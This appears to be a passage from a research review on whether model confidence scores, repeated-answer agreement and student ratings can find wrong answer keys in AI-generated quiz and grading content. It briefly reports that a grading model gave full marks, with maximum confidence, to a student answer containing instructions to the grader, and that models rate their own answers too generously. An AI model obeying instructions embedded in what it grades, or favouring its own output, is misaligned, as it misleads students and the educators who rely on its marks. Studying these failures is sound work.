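The two invented question banks with 5% of their items wrong have almost the same Brier score, but its parts differ. In the bank where every item scores 0.95, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.0475. In the bank where wrong items score 0.97 and correct ones 0.99, reliability is 0.0471 and resolution is 0.0475, which gives a Brier score of 0.0471. Only the second bank's confidence scores can be used to find errors, and they separate every wrong item from the correct ones.

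Alves and Vermeersch found a milder version of this contrast in real scores. The table also gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the scores and the share of correct answers. The last column shows the share of answers a platform could accept without review if 95% of the accepted answers had to be correct.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
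|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 62.1% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 22.7% |
| Token probability, answer only | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 15.4% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0% |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error in the table but was the worst at finding errors, so an auditor choosing by calibration error alone would have picked the least useful method. About 80% of the answers were correct, and the model gave nearly all answers a similar score, close to 80%. This kept the calibration error low, but the scores did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

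The hidden-state classifier's scores, by contrast, were too low, which is easier to fix. Alves and Vermeersch used Platt scaling, a formula that shifts the scores without changing their order, and cut the classifier's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. Its Brier score improved from 0.16 to 0.09, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.15. Rescaling can't separate answers that started with the same score.

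These results come from one small model, and SQuAD supplied 98.5% of the test questions. The other 164 questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and were too few to rank the methods. Stated confidence performed poorly here but, judging by the DeepSeek and Sonnet figures, may do better in larger models. The researchers work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study.

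They also left out sampling agreement because of its cost, but Ghosh and colleagues compared it with stated confidence on 842 questions. Sampling agreement had about twice the calibration error of stated confidence (0.068 against 0.033) and about twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032). The models Ghosh and colleagues tested were also small, with at most seven billion parameters, but the pattern is the same.

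A good Brier score doesn't by itself show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets nearly everything right has a low uncertainty term, which improves its Brier score even if its confidence never varies. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence in leading models, two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. They may have been better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, or they may just have answered more questions correctly.

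### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Chat software labels each message as coming from the user or the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that this label changes the confidence score. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer, and asked how confident each model was in that answer. In one version, the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other, as part of the user's message.

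Confidence was higher when an answer was presented as the model's own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for verbal labels. The comparison covered all four options for each question, so the models also rated answers they would not have chosen. The effect varied widely between models. For a stated percentage, it was 35 points in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and under two points in the largest Llama model. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, showed differences of 8 points for P(True), 11 for a stated percentage and 22 for verbal labels.

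Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own.

A platform that asks for a score in the same conversation in which the model wrote the key can reduce the inflation by starting a new conversation and presenting the key as something the user supplied. The study shows that this method improves calibration, but it doesn't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether the method also helps to find wrong keys. If every score dropped by 18 points, for example, the ranking would stay the same. Models may also grade their own work too generously when they act as judges.

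### Confidence as a trait of the model

A model's stated confidence may depend more on the model than on the answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models short answers written by three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to its author's age and gender and say how confident they were.

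When the models saw the answers without background, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, worse than the 33% expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. Each model's confidence stayed fairly close to its own average whether it was right or wrong. Over the main versions of the task, higher confidence went with correct answers only for Fable 5, and only weakly (correlation 0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no clear relationship. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, confidence was slightly higher when the answer was wrong, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.27. The score was therefore a much better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct.

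Guessing a writer's age is very different from checking a physics answer key. Lee also used only three texts, chosen because their style went against stereotype, with the 17-year-old writing the most formal one. Models misled by the same cue would repeatedly be confident and wrong, so the correlations probably look worse than they would on a varied set of questions.

Differences between models can make confidence scores misleading on a platform that uses more than one. If Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 both wrote questions and Fable 5 again stated lower confidence, sorting all the items by stated confidence would send Fable 5's to the reviewer first, even if they contained fewer errors. Althoubi found a similar problem with scores that combined six signals. A formula fitted to Google's Gemma 3 models had a calibration error of 0.34 on the Olmo 3 models, compared with 0.10 for a formula fitted to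 Olmo 3. An auditor should therefore rank each model's items separately and set a separate threshold for each model.

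## Whether confidence predicts correctness in educational content

Benchmarks such as SQuAD and GPQA test a model's confidence on questions that people wrote. Generated teaching material is a harder case, because the model wrote both the question and the answer. Low confidence may mean that the answer key is wrong, or that the question is too vague to have one right answer. Few researchers have tested confidence scores in this setting. Most of the evidence from education comes from grading students' answers.

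### One model tested on its own questions

*Generate-Then-Validate* (Wei, Stamper and Carvalho, 2026) is the most direct test. It used Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor. Phi-2 wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, with answer keys and explanations, for each of 41 learning objectives from an American high-school environmental science course. Simple rules removed malformed questions, such as those with duplicate options, which reduced the set from 8,200 to 6,043.

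Next, Phi-2 answered its own questions. The software shuffled the four options, added "none of the above" as a fifth, and read the probability that Phi-2 gave to each option letter. A question passed only if one of its original options had a probability above 90%. One question asked which factor contributes most to the degradation of mangroves. It failed because Phi-2 gave climate change 28%, urbanization 24%, overfishing 20%, "none of the above" 15% and pollution 13%. The confidence filter left 3,426 questions, and 3,205 of those also passed a check that they fitted their own learning objective better than the other 40.

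Phi-2 saw each question without any sign of which option it had originally marked correct. This avoids the inflated confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when an answer appears as the model's own earlier reply. But the selection rule, as written, does not require the high-probability option to match the answer key. A platform that copies the method should also check for a match, or it could keep a question because the model is confident in an answer that the key marks wrong.

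Seven middle-school science teachers then answered 64 of the surviving questions, also with "none of the above" as a fifth option. Phi-2's answer matched the majority of the teachers on 58 (90.6%). With so few questions, the true agreement rate could be between about 81% and 96%. About five sixths of the questions that passed the 90% threshold would also have passed a 95% threshold, so Phi-2's average confidence in the survivors was at least 94%. Its confidence scores may therefore have been slightly too high, but the sample is too small to be sure.

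The teachers saw none of the 2,617 questions the confidence filter removed. If Phi-2 would have matched the teachers on 90% of those as well, the filter discarded 43% of the questions without improving agreement. If it would have matched them on only half, the filter was very useful. The study's data can't distinguish these cases, so it gives no AUROC and no estimate of how many bad questions the filter caught.

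Wei and colleagues tried different thresholds with Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the teachers. Phi-2 and Gemini agreed on the answers with a kappa of 0.67 without a confidence filter and 0.91 with a 95% threshold. That is encouraging, but it measures agreement between two models, which had given the same wrong answer on four of the teachers' 64 questions. A strict threshold probably also favours easy questions, on which any two competent models would agree.

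The teachers also judged whether each question tested a given learning objective. They saw 32 of the questions alongside the objective Phi-2 had written each one for. For 11 of these, a majority said the question did not test the objective. All 32 had passed the 90% threshold, so a confident answer did not guarantee a relevant question.

Phi-2, released in 2023, is far weaker than the models that platforms use now. No newer study seems to have compared a current model's confidence in its own questions with experts' judgments of them.

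### When repeated attempts agree

Some developers instead filter generated questions by checking whether a model's repeated answers agree. *SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of hard mathematics problems that the chip company AMD built for training other models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote 23,437 problems and then solved each one twice more. The researchers kept a problem only if the two new answers were identical, which left 17,578, or three quarters. They took this agreement as strong evidence that a problem was well posed and its answer checkable.

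Such a filter works well against occasional slips. Suppose a model solves the trolley question correctly 70% of the time and otherwise answers 12 metres. Two attempts both give 12 metres 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and five attempts all do so only 0.2% of the time. However, the filter also rejects many sound questions, since five attempts all give the right answer only 17% of the time.

Checking whether attempts agree can miss a consistent mistake. If the model confuses distance with final speed on 98% of its attempts, two attempts will agree on 12 metres 96% of the time and ten will all agree 82% of the time, so adding attempts does little to catch this kind of error. In SAND-Math, the same model wrote the problems and made both attempts, so any misconception it had could affect all three steps.

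A later step in SAND-Math may even have raised the share of wrong answer keys. To make the collection harder, Manem and colleagues kept only the problems on which another model, Qwen2.5-32B, failed to reach the agreed answer. When the agreed answer was wrong, a correct solution from Qwen counted as a failure, so the problem stayed in. If 5% of the 16,281 problems at this stage had wrong keys and Qwen never gave the same wrong answer, all 814 of those problems would have been among the 9,211 kept, and the share of wrong keys would have risen to 8.8%. A quiz platform that selects "challenging" questions this way would run the same risk.

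Agreement is also a limited predictor of correctness on existing benchmarks. In all twelve settings that Ding tested, the majority answer was correct more often when agreement was higher, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6.

A couple of years ago, models often gave answers that didn't match their own answer keys. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) had eleven open models write short commonsense questions. Each question described an event and offered two possible causes or results, one of which the model marked as more plausible. When the models later answered their own questions, they chose the marked option 51% to 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

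Human raters then checked 300 questions from each model. Phi-2, which Wei and colleagues later used, had matched its own key on 83% of its questions, but the raters found only 44% valid, meaning that people agreed with the key. Many of the invalid questions had two equally plausible options or a vague premise.

These figures give a rough estimate of how well a mismatch between Phi-2's answer and its own key identified invalid questions. Phi-2 chose its own key on 99% of its valid questions. Its overall rate was 83%, so it must have chosen its own key on about 70% of the invalid ones. A mismatch would therefore have flagged about 30% of the invalid questions and almost none of the valid ones. An auditor could take a mismatch seriously, but a match would have been weak evidence that a question was valid.

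Models still contradict themselves in more recent work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports how closely models, as evaluators, agreed with what they had produced as generators. Agreement averaged 0.66 across twelve kinds of test, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.94 on a test of valid examples, 0.47 on one involving "none of the above", and slightly worse than chance (−0.11) on one involving correct answers given for incomplete reasons.

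### Evidence from grading students' answers

When a model grades, it compares a student's answer with a rubric or a reference answer, and researchers compare its verdict with a human marker's. Grading differs from checking an answer key because people usually wrote the question and some of the uncertainty comes from the student's answer. For example, a half-finished sentence can be hard to mark however well the marker knows the subject. Still, these studies cover thousands of human-marked answers to school and university questions.

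*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of confidence score across seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The models decided whether students' answers met a stated requirement. The answers came from the datasets RiceChem (long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (short answers to school science questions) and Beetle (short answers about electric circuits).

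The table gives averages for the four largest models, which graded between 72% and 78% of answers correctly. Each cell gives the calibration error (lower is better), followed by the AUROC for telling right grades from wrong ones.

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Token probability | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.64 | 0.22 / 0.56 |
| SciEntsBank | 0.12 / 0.64 | 0.22 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 0.55 |
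| Beetle | 0.16 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.54 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error on every dataset. Across all seven models, its error averaged 0.166, compared with 0.229 for sampling agreement and 0.235 for token probability. But none of the methods separated right grades from wrong ones well, and token probability was slightly better at this than stated confidence on two of the three datasets. Sampling agreement was the worst at it, probably because all five attempts gave the same verdict in 89.5% of cases, which gave most grades the same top confidence score.

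The weak separation limits how much grading a platform could automate. Suppose a school accepts a model's grades only above a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among them to 5%. In the best case Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SciEntsBank, 19.5% of the grades would have qualified, and a teacher would have had to mark the rest.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, ranked the three scores differently on part of SciEntsBank. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that was also one of the seven in the earlier study. Sampling agreement had the lowest calibration error (0.029), followed by stated confidence (0.051) and token probability (0.096). Unlike Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, they first rescaled every score using human marks for a tenth of the answers.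 This may explain much of the difference, because rescaling removes the advantage of a score that happens to start near the right level.

Cong and colleagues found the model's confidence insufficient by itself, even after rescaling, so they added information about the students' answers. Software grouped answers with similar meanings and measured how mixed the human marks were within each group. If markers had accepted some answers in a group and rejected others, a new answer in that group was probably hard to grade. A classifier combined this measure with the three confidence scores and the length of the answer. Its Brier score was 0.138, compared with 0.186 for sampling agreement, the best single score. The model's grades were 70% accurate overall, and about 90% accurate after excluding the 40% with the lowest combined confidence.

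In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to mark student answers. The system accepted marks above a confidence threshold and sent the other answers for teacher review, which the researchers simulated using existing marks. On a data-mining course at Stockholm University, the system accepted 35% of the answers. Agreement with the teacher's marks, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was much higher on the accepted answers (0.882) than on those sent for review (0.535).

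However, the accepted group contained only 46 answers, and the results were weaker elsewhere. According to the paper's summary, the system can grade 35% to 65% of answers with an agreement of at least 0.80 across three datasets. On SciEntsBank, agreement on the accepted answers never reached 0.80. It was 0.764 after the first round of corrections, 0.410 after the second and 0.715 after the third.

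*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference, tested a later version on 180 answers from a 2025 exam in the same course. The system sent 29 answers to the teacher, including 9 of the 12 large errors, in which the model's mark was off by at least two. A random 29 would have included about two of these errors. With a stricter threshold, the system sent 53 answers and caught 11 of the errors.

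Small errors were harder to catch. The model's mark differed from the teacher's on 46 of the 180 answers, and the system accepted 27 of those 46 marks. Some one-mark differences may be matters of judgement, but an answer key is usually either right or wrong, so an auditor can't assume that confidence will identify errors in keys as well as it identified large marking errors here.

Before it could grade, the system also needed 796 human-marked answers from the same exam, 657 for training and 139 to calibrate its confidence. With the 29 answers sent to the teacher, people marked 825 of the 976 answers, and the model's marks stood for only 151. In a larger exam, the initial marking would cover a smaller share of the answers. Skipping it would be risky, because scores calibrated on earlier years' exams were overconfident on the new one. Raikote and colleagues also tested answers that contained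 instructions to the grader. A version of the system with too little training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer containing a request for them.

### Why stated confidence does well in some studies

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found stated confidence to be the best-calibrated score, but Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) found it uninformative and left it out of their analysis. In their study, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities and reported their confidence with every mark.

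Distinguishing calibration from separation resolves much of the conflict. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study, the best-calibrated model was gpt-oss-120b. Most of its stated confidence fell between 0.7 and 0.9, and between 74% and 79% of its grades were right, depending on the dataset. Its confidence was therefore roughly right on average, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right grades from wrong ones, averaged only 0.67, and this was the highest among the large models. Alves and Vermeersch found a more extreme version of this pattern with Gemma 2.

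Some models' stated confidence hardly varies. In Lee's authorship task, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 5.2 points.

The calibration of scores like these depends on the course. A model whose confidence stays at 80% looks well calibrated in a course where it gets 80% of the answers right and overconfident in one where it gets 60% right. Model performance varied between universities on the assignments that Corsi and colleagues collected. The best weighted kappa with human marks was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model came first at all three. Agreement between human markers also varies. Earlier studies of psychology marking in Britain found correlations between two markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93.

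Raikote and colleagues found that the direction of the error can also differ between courses. They corrected the scores by dividing the model's log-probabilities by a constant, then converting the results back to probabilities. A constant below 1 raises the top score, and one above 1 lowers it. The best constant was 0.34 for the data-mining course, where confidence had been too low, and 1.82 for a set of engineering courses, where it had been too high. Using either correction on the other subject would have made the scores worse, so a platform that offers both would need marked examples from each.

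### Difficulty labels

Models often attach other ratings to the questions they write, and these can be just as unreliable. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) tested difficulty labels in two undergraduate data-science courses at Drexel University. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 378 multiple-choice questions from the lectures, in sets of two easy, two medium and two hard. Instructors used 311 of them in class and collected 7,888 answers from 54 students, who did not see the labels.

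The researchers measured real difficulty as the share of students who answered a question wrongly. The models' difficulty labels barely correlated with it (0.06). The models also rated each question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that runs from recall to more demanding tasks such as analysis. These ratings correlated strongly with the difficulty labels (0.90) but were no better at predicting real difficulty (0.02). The two ratings agreed because the models produced them together, so their agreement was not evidence that either was right.

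The test was seriously limited because, on about 70% of the questions, every student who answered was correct. The labels had no difference in difficulty to predict among those questions. With so many ties and three equally common labels, even perfect labels could have reached a correlation of only about 0.8. The measured difficulty was also imprecise because each question had an average of 25 answers. The labels may therefore be somewhat better than the correlation of 0.06 suggests, and they might do better in a class that found the material harder.

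The models may also have been following a quota rather than judging difficulty. The prompt required two questions at each level, so they had to write two "hard" questions even for a lecture with no hard material. An and Wang found that the "hard" questions tended to have longer wording and options and to contain numbers more often. But students tended to find questions with longer options slightly easier (a correlation of −0.18).

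## What student ratings measure

Confidence scores and difficulty labels both come from a model, so a rating from a student who has used the item might expose a mistake that a model repeats with confidence. The largest collection of such ratings comes from the VitalSource study, in which Johnson and colleagues recorded 5,214,211 sessions between January 2022 and January 2024. In those sessions, 432,930 students answered 809,848 generated questions in 9,320 online textbooks.

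### Two thumbs down per thousand sessions

After a student answered a question, the page displayed "Was this question helpful?" with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Students seldom used them, giving 3.31 thumbs up and 2.00 thumbs down per 1,000 sessions. Only 3.49% of students ever rated a question, and 97.18% of questions received no rating.

VitalSource's software generated these questions using fixed rules, not a large language model. It ranked the sentences in each part of a textbook by importance and replaced a word with a blank in each of the high-ranking ones. The completed sentences are therefore about as accurate as the textbook. Students could object to the choice of sentence or word, but they can't have seen many wrong answer keys. The study shows what affects ratings when factual errors are rare, but not how students react to a wrong answer key.

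The strongest influence on ratings was whether the student's first answer was right. Students gave 3.04 thumbs down per 1,000 sessions after a wrong first answer and 1.19 after a right one. Sessions that began with a wrong answer made up 44% of the total but produced two thirds of the thumbs down. This helps an auditor a little, because an incorrect answer key marks correct answers wrong, which should annoy the students who gave them. But sound questions that are hard also annoy students, and the log records the same thumbs down in both cases.

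Thumbs-down rates also varied with the missing word. Questions with an adverb as the answer drew 5.23 thumbs down per 1,000 sessions, compared with 1.76 for adjectives. One question that drew several complaints asked students to supply "successfully" in a sentence about rats finding their way through a maze. The odds of a thumbs down were about 2.4 times as high for questions built on a chapter's least important sentence as for those built on its most important one. Thumbs-up rates varied much less. The rate was 3.64 after a right first answer and 2.91 after a wrong one, and most question features had no clear effect on it.

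Ratings also depended heavily on who gave them. Johnson and colleagues found that a statistical model with a baseline for each student fitted the ratings much better than one with a baseline for each question. A thumbs down from someone who dislikes most questions is weaker evidence than one from someone who rarely complains, so an auditor could weight each rating by the student's history. However, few students have much history, since those who rated at all gave fewer than two ratings each on average.

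Early in the project, members of the development team reviewed some questions before release. Reviewed questions drew 1.54 thumbs down per 1,000 sessions, compared with 2.03 for unreviewed ones. After adjustment for the other features, review had no significant effect in either the model with question baselines or the one with student baselines. In an earlier version of the study, Johnson, Dittel and Van Campenhout's *Investigating Student Ratings with Features of Automatically Generated Questions* (2024), review was significant only in a model that did not account for repeated answers from the same student or to the same question.

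Expert review may still be useful. The reviewers looked for badly extracted text and for words such as "this" with nothing to refer to. They did not check the subject matter, and they would have found few factual errors if they had, because the questions were copied from textbooks.

### One thumbs down as a flag

The VitalSource figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong items a platform with LLM-written content would find through ratings. Questions averaged about 6.4 sessions each. Suppose a bank of 1,000 items gets the same number of answers per item, 50 of the items are wrong, and the platform flags any item that receives a thumbs down. Suppose also that good items receive the ordinary 2 thumbs down per 1,000 answers, and wrong items receive ten times as many, or 20.

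The chance that a wrong item receives at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^6.4 ≈ 0.12

For a good item, the same formula with 0.002 gives a flag probability of about 0.013. The platform therefore flags about 6 of the 50 wrong items and 12 of the 950 good ones. Recall is 12%, and two thirds of the flags are false.

Items without a thumbs down are only slightly less likely to be wrong than the bank as a whole. About 44 of these 982 items (4.5%) are wrong, compared with 5% of all items.

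A stricter flag has fewer false alarms but finds almost nothing unless each item gets many more answers:

| Answers per item | Thumbs down needed | Wrong items flagged (of 50) | Good items flagged (of 950) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| 6.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 83% |
| 100 | 1 | 43 | 172 | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 30 | 17 | 64% |

VitalSource's two-thumbs rule has removed about one fill-in-the-blank question in 1,500. The company also removes questions that students' answers show to be too hard. The table suggests that the two-thumbs rule makes sense for popular questions and does little for the rest. A fixed threshold of one thumbs down gets worse as answers accumulate, because almost every question eventually gets a thumbs down. Real answers are also concentrated on popular questions, which would push recall below 12% for the same average number of answers per question.

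The tenfold rate is an assumption and is probably too high. If students gave thumbs down to an item with a wrong key only because they dislike being marked wrong, its rate would be closer to the 3.04 that VitalSource recorded after wrong first answers. At that rate, the one-thumb flag would find about 2% of the wrong items, and only about 7% of its flags would be correct, which is hardly better than picking items at random.

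The share of wrong items is also hard to estimate from ratings, because harder questions can also raise the rate of thumbs down, even when they are sound. Under the tenfold assumption, doubling the share of wrong items from 5% to 10% would raise the overall rate from 2.9 to 3.8 thumbs down per 1,000 answers. At VitalSource's rates, harder questions that increased wrong first answers from 44% to 70% would raise it from 2.0 to about 2.5.

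Platforms can collect far more ratings than VitalSource does. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied an introductory programming course at Berkeley where GPT-4 commented on every failed submission and students were then invited to rate the comment. Students rated the comments on about 38% of the submissions in the sample, whereas VitalSource received ratings in 0.5% of sessions. The Berkeley students were enrolled in a course and stuck on its assignments, which may explain part of the difference. With that many ratings, an auditor would have enough data but would still need to know whether students recognise errors.

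### How often learners notice an error

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by building a chatbot for introductory statistics and programming specific factual errors into some of its answers. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, used it while working through practice problems. They could consult an online textbook and search engines, and could earn a small bonus by using a button under each reply to report problems.

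A learner had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to the university's own account, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025). Participants who met errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, while those who met none got 60% to 66%. The gap is very large, but the experiment did not rely purely on random assignment, so differences between the groups may account for some of it.

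These conditions were much better than those on an ordinary platform. The worked example assumed that 2% of students who saw a wrong item would give it a thumbs down, and Li's learners reported errors at several times that rate. If six students each had an independent 15% chance of reporting a wrong quiz item, at least one would report it 62% of the time. But a chatbot's reply usually has only one reader. Students taught by the same teacher from the same textbook may also all miss an error for the same reason, which would lower the 62% figure.

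Interviews and surveys suggested why people missed so many errors. Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which fails when they know little about the subject or are mistaken about it. Others assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. An auditor who compares courses by their number of reports could therefore overestimate the accuracy of a beginners' course or one with many non-native English speakers.

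*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment that varied how the chatbot wrote. Shorter replies helped learners notice errors that involved faulty logic, though learners consulted other sources no more than before. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, fewer learners adopted wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Uncertainty expressed in every reply does not show which replies are wrong, just as an auditor cannot rank items that all have a confidence score of 0.95. A change in style can also change the number of reports when the error rate stays the same, so the audit log should record when a platform shortens its explanations or adds a warning.

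In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to one of four groups for twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, and the fourth received none. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners judged it to be. Learners who knew more about the subject, as measured by a test beforehand, were better at identifying the faulty feedback. So learners as a group can tell bad feedback from good when a researcher asks them about accuracy, but a platform would still have to find the individual errors, which make up far less than half of the feedback in ordinary use.

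*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) describes an older experiment in which the subject was too hard for the raters. In February 2023, the researchers gave 97 students at Göttingen three mechanics questions, each with four answers attributed to ChatGPT. The researchers had written one correct answer to each question. ChatGPT had written the other nine answers, which were all wrong, incomplete or misleading.

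On the two easier questions, students rated the correct answer clearly highest for accuracy, and the gap was wider among those who expected to do well on the question themselves. The third question asked why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass gather in the middle after someone stirs the water. Friction with the bottom slows the water there and sets up a second current, which carries the scraps inwards. One of ChatGPT's answers gave a "buoyancy effect" as the cause instead, and students rated it nearly as accurate as the correct explanation. The difference was small but statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says students rated the two equally good. On this question, students who thought they knew the material were hardly any better at judging the answers than the others.

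Good writing also affected students' judgments. Their ratings of an answer's language and its accuracy correlated at 0.45 to 0.60 across the three questions. Some correlation is reasonable, since a clear explanation is easier to check. But current models write more fluently than the ChatGPT of January 2023, and their remaining errors are probably harder to spot. About half of the Göttingen students had never used ChatGPT, so students today may be more sceptical.

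### Students and experts on the same material

Two studies collected ratings from both students and experts for the same generated material. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 22 multiple-choice questions for a university course on language processing. The 45 students who sat the test gave the questions an average of 3.8 stars out of five, while the experts gave 4.5.

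The students may have been harsher because of their instructions. They knew that a model had written the test, and their teachers had told them their criticism would count for more than their test scores. They also had to suggest a similar or better question for at least half of the items. Besides giving stars, students could label a question reasonable, too easy, complicated or ambiguous. A question's star rating correlated strongly with the share of students who called it reasonable (0.95) and less strongly with test scores (0.48). The researchers took the second correlation to mean that students gave harder questions fewer stars. The experts had considered all 22 questions good enough to use without changes, so the comparison shows how strict each group was, but not whether either would have caught a wrong answer key.

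*Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because some of the hints it studied were bad. Students in an online data-science course at the University of Michigan could ask GPT-4 for a hint and then mark it helpful or unhelpful. They rated 139 of 158 hints. After the course, two experienced Python teachers judged each hint together. A high-quality hint had to be correct, informative and easy to understand, without giving away too much of the solution.

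| | Low quality (experts) | High quality (experts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: unhelpful | 23 | 37 | 60 |
| Students: helpful | 11 | 68 | 79 |
| Total | 34 | 105 | 139 |

If an auditor had treated "unhelpful" ratings as flags, recall would have been 68% and precision 38%, compared with 24% for hints picked at random. The AUROC would have been 0.66, similar to that of the stated confidence of models that grade students' answers. If only 5% of the hints were bad, precision would fall to about 9% at the same recall and false-alarm rate. These figures are only a rough guide to how well students would spot factual errors, because they come from 34 students and some of the low-quality hints may have been correct but too revealing.

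In ten of the 37 false alarms, students seem to have wanted more detail than the teachers thought good for them. In eight, the hint addressed a real bug but not the one the student was worried about. One student was struggling to combine several spreadsheets, and the hint was to check the file path. An expert reading the code afterwards could easily approve such a hint, because the code did not show what the student was worried about. These ratings record a failure to help, but an auditor using them to find false statements would check the wrong items.

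### Helpful but wrong

Students can give a false explanation a good rating. Of the 11 hints that students called helpful and experts rated low, most were partly incorrect. Phung and colleagues suggest that the students may have used the correct part to fix their programs. If so, the students were right that the hints helped them. But a platform that kept those hints because of their ratings would still show the incorrect part to the next student.

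The same problem appears outside education. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), members of the public judged whether an AI's answers were correct after reading different kinds of explanation. They found explanations most helpful when a model had written them after the answer, independently of how the answer was produced. They rated the model's own reasoning helpful least often, in 56.5% of responses. People were worse at recognising wrong answers when the explanations were more convincing.

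Low ratings were a useful signal. When people found certain kinds of explanation unhelpful, they trusted the accompanying answers less, and most of those answers were wrong. VitalSource's thumbs-down ratings also varied more with the properties of a question than its thumbs-up ratings did. An auditor should probably pay attention to bad ratings and give good ones little weight as evidence that an item is correct.

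High ratings don't show that students have learned more. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), participants rated feedback with an explanation as more effective than feedback that only gave the right answer, but the explanations did not reliably improve their learning. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 college students training as tutors, some of whom received feedback from GPT-3.5 and could mark it as helpful, not helpful or incorrect. The overwhelming majority of those who rated it chose "helpful", but after the researchers adjusted for who tended to ask for feedback, it had significantly improved test scores in two of the seven lessons.

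At Berkeley, the quality of the tutor's comments explained almost none of the variation in students' ratings. Niousha and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each comment on eight criteria, including whether it identified a real mistake and whether its guidance was correct and relevant. Together with measures of whether students acted on the advice, these labels improved the prediction of a helpful rating by less than 1% on a standard measure of fit. But correct and relevant guidance raised the odds of a helpful rating by about 40%. Identifying the student's mistake lowered the odds, other things being equal, perhaps because students stuck on an assignment want to know what to do next.

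This result is limited because GPT-4.1's labels agreed only moderately with those of human markers, and because roughly nine comments in ten met the criterion for guidance, which left few bad ones to detect. Berkeley's five-point scale included an option for "misleading or wrong" feedback, which is what an auditor would want. But the analysis merged that option with two milder complaints, so it does not test whether students used the option correctly.

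### Faults that students are well placed to see

Students see an item as it appears on their screens, so they notice when a diagram fails to load or a formula turns into raw code. The model that wrote the text can't detect these faults, and an expert who checks the items in a spreadsheet will miss them too. Students also find out quickly when a question is ambiguous, because they have to commit to one reading of it. A cluster of thumbs down soon after an item's release is a good reason to check the page for problems like these.

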